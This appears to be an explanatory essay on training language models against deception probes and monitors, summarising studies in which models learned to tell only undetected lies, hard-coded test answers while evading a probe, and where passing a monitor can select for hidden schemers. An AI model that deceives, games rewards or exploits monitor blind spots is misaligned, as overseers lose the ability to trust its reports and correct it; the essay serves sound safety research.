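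When a probe or monitor supplies a training penalty, each gradient update changes all the trained parameters in a direction that lowers that penalty. Thousands of updates can turn an ordinary misaligned model into one that evades detection, so an evasive model doesn't have to arise by chance.

The comparison is less favourable when developers learn from the results. MacDermott acknowledges that, unlike in a random search, developers use past validation scores to choose what to try next and usually aim for the highest score they can get. They can overfit to a validation set this way, although in practice this is a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. Retraining a flagged model is riskier than starting again, because a small change may be enough to turn it into a misaligned model that passes. Copying the models that pass into the next round would compound the selection, as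 population-based training did in the myopia experiments.

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on MacDermott's post, is that the training ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose the even odds mean that either every candidate is aligned or none is. A model that passes at the first attempt still has an 18% chance of being misaligned. But a developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get one in either case, so half of the developers who do this will end up with a misaligned model. A model that passes after one failed candidate has a 64% chance of being misaligned, and one that passes after two has a 93% chance. Anyone judging the final model would therefore need to know how many others the developer had discarded.

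MacDermott agreed that checking helps only if some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work, even if alignment turned out to be easy.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests a use for this kind of iteration. Developers could use a misalignment detector to test ways of preventing or removing misalignment, or even train against it, and this would be more useful the more robust the detector was. The essay also warns that, with enough optimisation pressure, researchers might be able to make any model look misaligned, so they would have to show that they had not pushed too hard.

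### Monitors that weaken without being trained against

A detector may become less reliable even if it is kept out of the reward. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments in which training against a language-model monitor sometimes made a separate deception probe less accurate, and training against the probe sometimes weakened the monitor. The post treats both effects as a general form of feedback spillover.

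In the even-odds example, if the detection rate fell from 80% to 50%, the probability that a passing model was misaligned would double from 18% to 36%, even though the developer had never used the detector in the reward. The post recommends relying on a held-out monitor only when there is an empirical or theoretical reason to think training won't degrade it, and describes safety arguments based on such monitors as less reassuring than people had hoped.

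The stop-gradient keeps the probe's loss from changing the model, but further training can still make the probe inaccurate, because W and b stay fixed while the activations they were fitted to change. Alain and Bengio avoided this problem by assuming that each probe was always the best linear classifier for the network's current features. A developer can refit a deception probe after training, but this requires new examples of the current model being deceptive, identified without relying on the old probe.

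### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a detector does influence training. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the background. In one example, a chief financial officer asks about problems with an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies that anything happened.

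The researchers fitted a probe to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, using correct labels for 5% of the examples. They then simulated human raters who valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie the probe missed at 2 and a lie it detected at −1. The raters preferred the higher-valued answer in each pair, and the researchers trained models on these preferences with two algorithms. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the model learned from the fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO, the model wrote its own answers, and a reward model trained on the preferences scored them.

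| Algorithm | Lies caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly once the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. The models then lied in over 85% of their answers and almost always evaded the detector. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

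A model can learn to lie even when a detector catches 70% of lies. If an undetected lie earns a reward of 2, a detected lie earns −1 and the truth earns 1, the average lie earns only 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1. But a model that writes its own answers during training can discover which lies go undetected and tell only those, earning 2 each time. Wong and colleagues found the same weakness in reward-hacking monitors, whose blind spots did more damage than random errors. DPO models never tried out their own lies during training, which probably made the detector's blind spots harder to find.

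The KL penalty made a large difference to GRPO when the detector caught about 70% of lies. With a weak penalty, around 90% of answers contained undetected lies, while a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. At the weakest setting, every answer followed the same template, opening with a note of caution and a vague reference to "initial reports". The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies.

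None of these conditions removed the incentive to lie. Cundy and Gleave point out that the best possible policy was still to tell lies that the detector missed. They suggest that a sensitive detector left so few undetected lies in the data that the reward model failed to learn that such lies were worth more. When they used a stronger reward model with access to the true rewards, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was present but hidden from the learner, and a better learner might find it.

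The evasive models were still detectable. Many of the lies from the model in the second row of the table scored just below the threshold used in training but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies. They also recommend combining it with a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model, an algorithm with little exploration, and other monitors kept out of training to check for evasion. They are unsure whether this will work for larger models. Probes tend to become more accurate as models grow, but larger reward models would need fewer examples to learn that undetected lies are rewarded.

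Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, studied coding tasks in which models learned to hard-code the expected test answers, a more natural form of cheating than telling lies that raters had been set up to prefer. They penalised responses that a deception probe flagged. Some models became honest, while others kept cheating and evaded the probe, usually by writing text that justified the hack. In some models, the probe stopped responding because the activations themselves had changed, but this happened with or without the penalty, which suggests it was a side effect of reinforcement learning. Their theory agrees with the two-part gradient above, since a policy gradient rewards evasive text but does not directly push the model to disguise its activations. Models became honest when both the probe penalty and the KL penalty were strong enough.

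### Rewards from a frozen copy

The most favourable evidence for training on internal signals comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model, to make fewer false claims. Checking a long answer normally requires a more capable model to search the web for every claim. A probe is much cheaper to run and estimates the model's own uncertainty about each claim.

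One probe finds each factual claim in the model's answer, and another estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model receives it again in a separate context and maintains, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. During training, these reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The frozen copy also produces written judgements of whether the response is legible and on topic, and the reward is the product of these judgements and the probe's score.

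The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Of that, only 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 13 came from successful corrections and retractions, and 35 came from inserting these while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims when it used the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections, so the reward accounts for only part of the full system's reduction.

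The model doesn't seem to have learned to evade the probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked the results with web search, also found fewer false claims, and the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6). The reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, although they had been fitted to the original model's. However, Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so the main evaluation could have missed errors that Gemini and the probes shared. The researchers audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

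A frozen copy doesn't explain the success by itself. Freezing the copy keeps the model in training from evading a detector by changing its own activations, but the model can still do so by changing its text. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and their GRPO models evaded it through their choice of words. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent likewise learned to sway a frozen copy through the tone of its summaries.

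The competing incentives probably mattered more. In the lie-detector experiment, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth, whereas no part of Goodfire's reward directly favoured a false correction over a true one. The model could still have earned more by writing corrections that scored well on the probe without being correct, but Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier. They trained for only 360 steps and warn that further optimisation could change this.

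The reward's low cost is a strong argument for the method. Computing it for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064. The probes were also better than Gemma's own written scores at choosing among 256 corrections drawn for each false claim. The corrections they selected succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about accuracy that was missing from its written scores.

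### Which detectors to keep in reserve

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that developers can't keep every measure of alignment out of training, because an ordinary training objective already includes many imperfect ones. Some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. Which ones a developer holds back determines how well it can later assess the model and how much retraining is likely to cost. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that training on such proxies can produce the behaviour they stand for. As possible evidence, it cites current language models, which are fairly well aligned in some important respects.

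The risk is easier to see with scheming, in which an AI system conceals its goals to avoid correction. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* distinguishes aligned models from strong schemers, which the monitor can't catch. Suppose that 30% of candidates are aligned, 60% are schemers that the monitor would catch, and 10% are strong schemers. If the developer trains until the monitor no longer flags the model, and the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers stays at 3 to 1, the chance of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%, but the chance of an undetected schemer also rises from 10% to 25%. The essay concludes that anyone mainly concerned with catastrophe should almost never train against such a monitor.

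The essay then considers whether training might generalise, so that models become aligned more often than they become better at hiding. In this example, the ratio of aligned to hiding models would have to triple to 9 to 1 to keep the chance of an undetected schemer at its original 10%. Goodfire's results suggest that training can generalise well for factual errors, which a model has little to gain from hiding. These results are much weaker evidence about a model that has reasons to deceive the detector.

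Developers also have few reliable detectors. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer with several detectors that make different mistakes could use one in training and then test the others for spillover. If only one detector were good, the developer would have no independent way to tell whether training had made the model honest or taught it to evade that detector.
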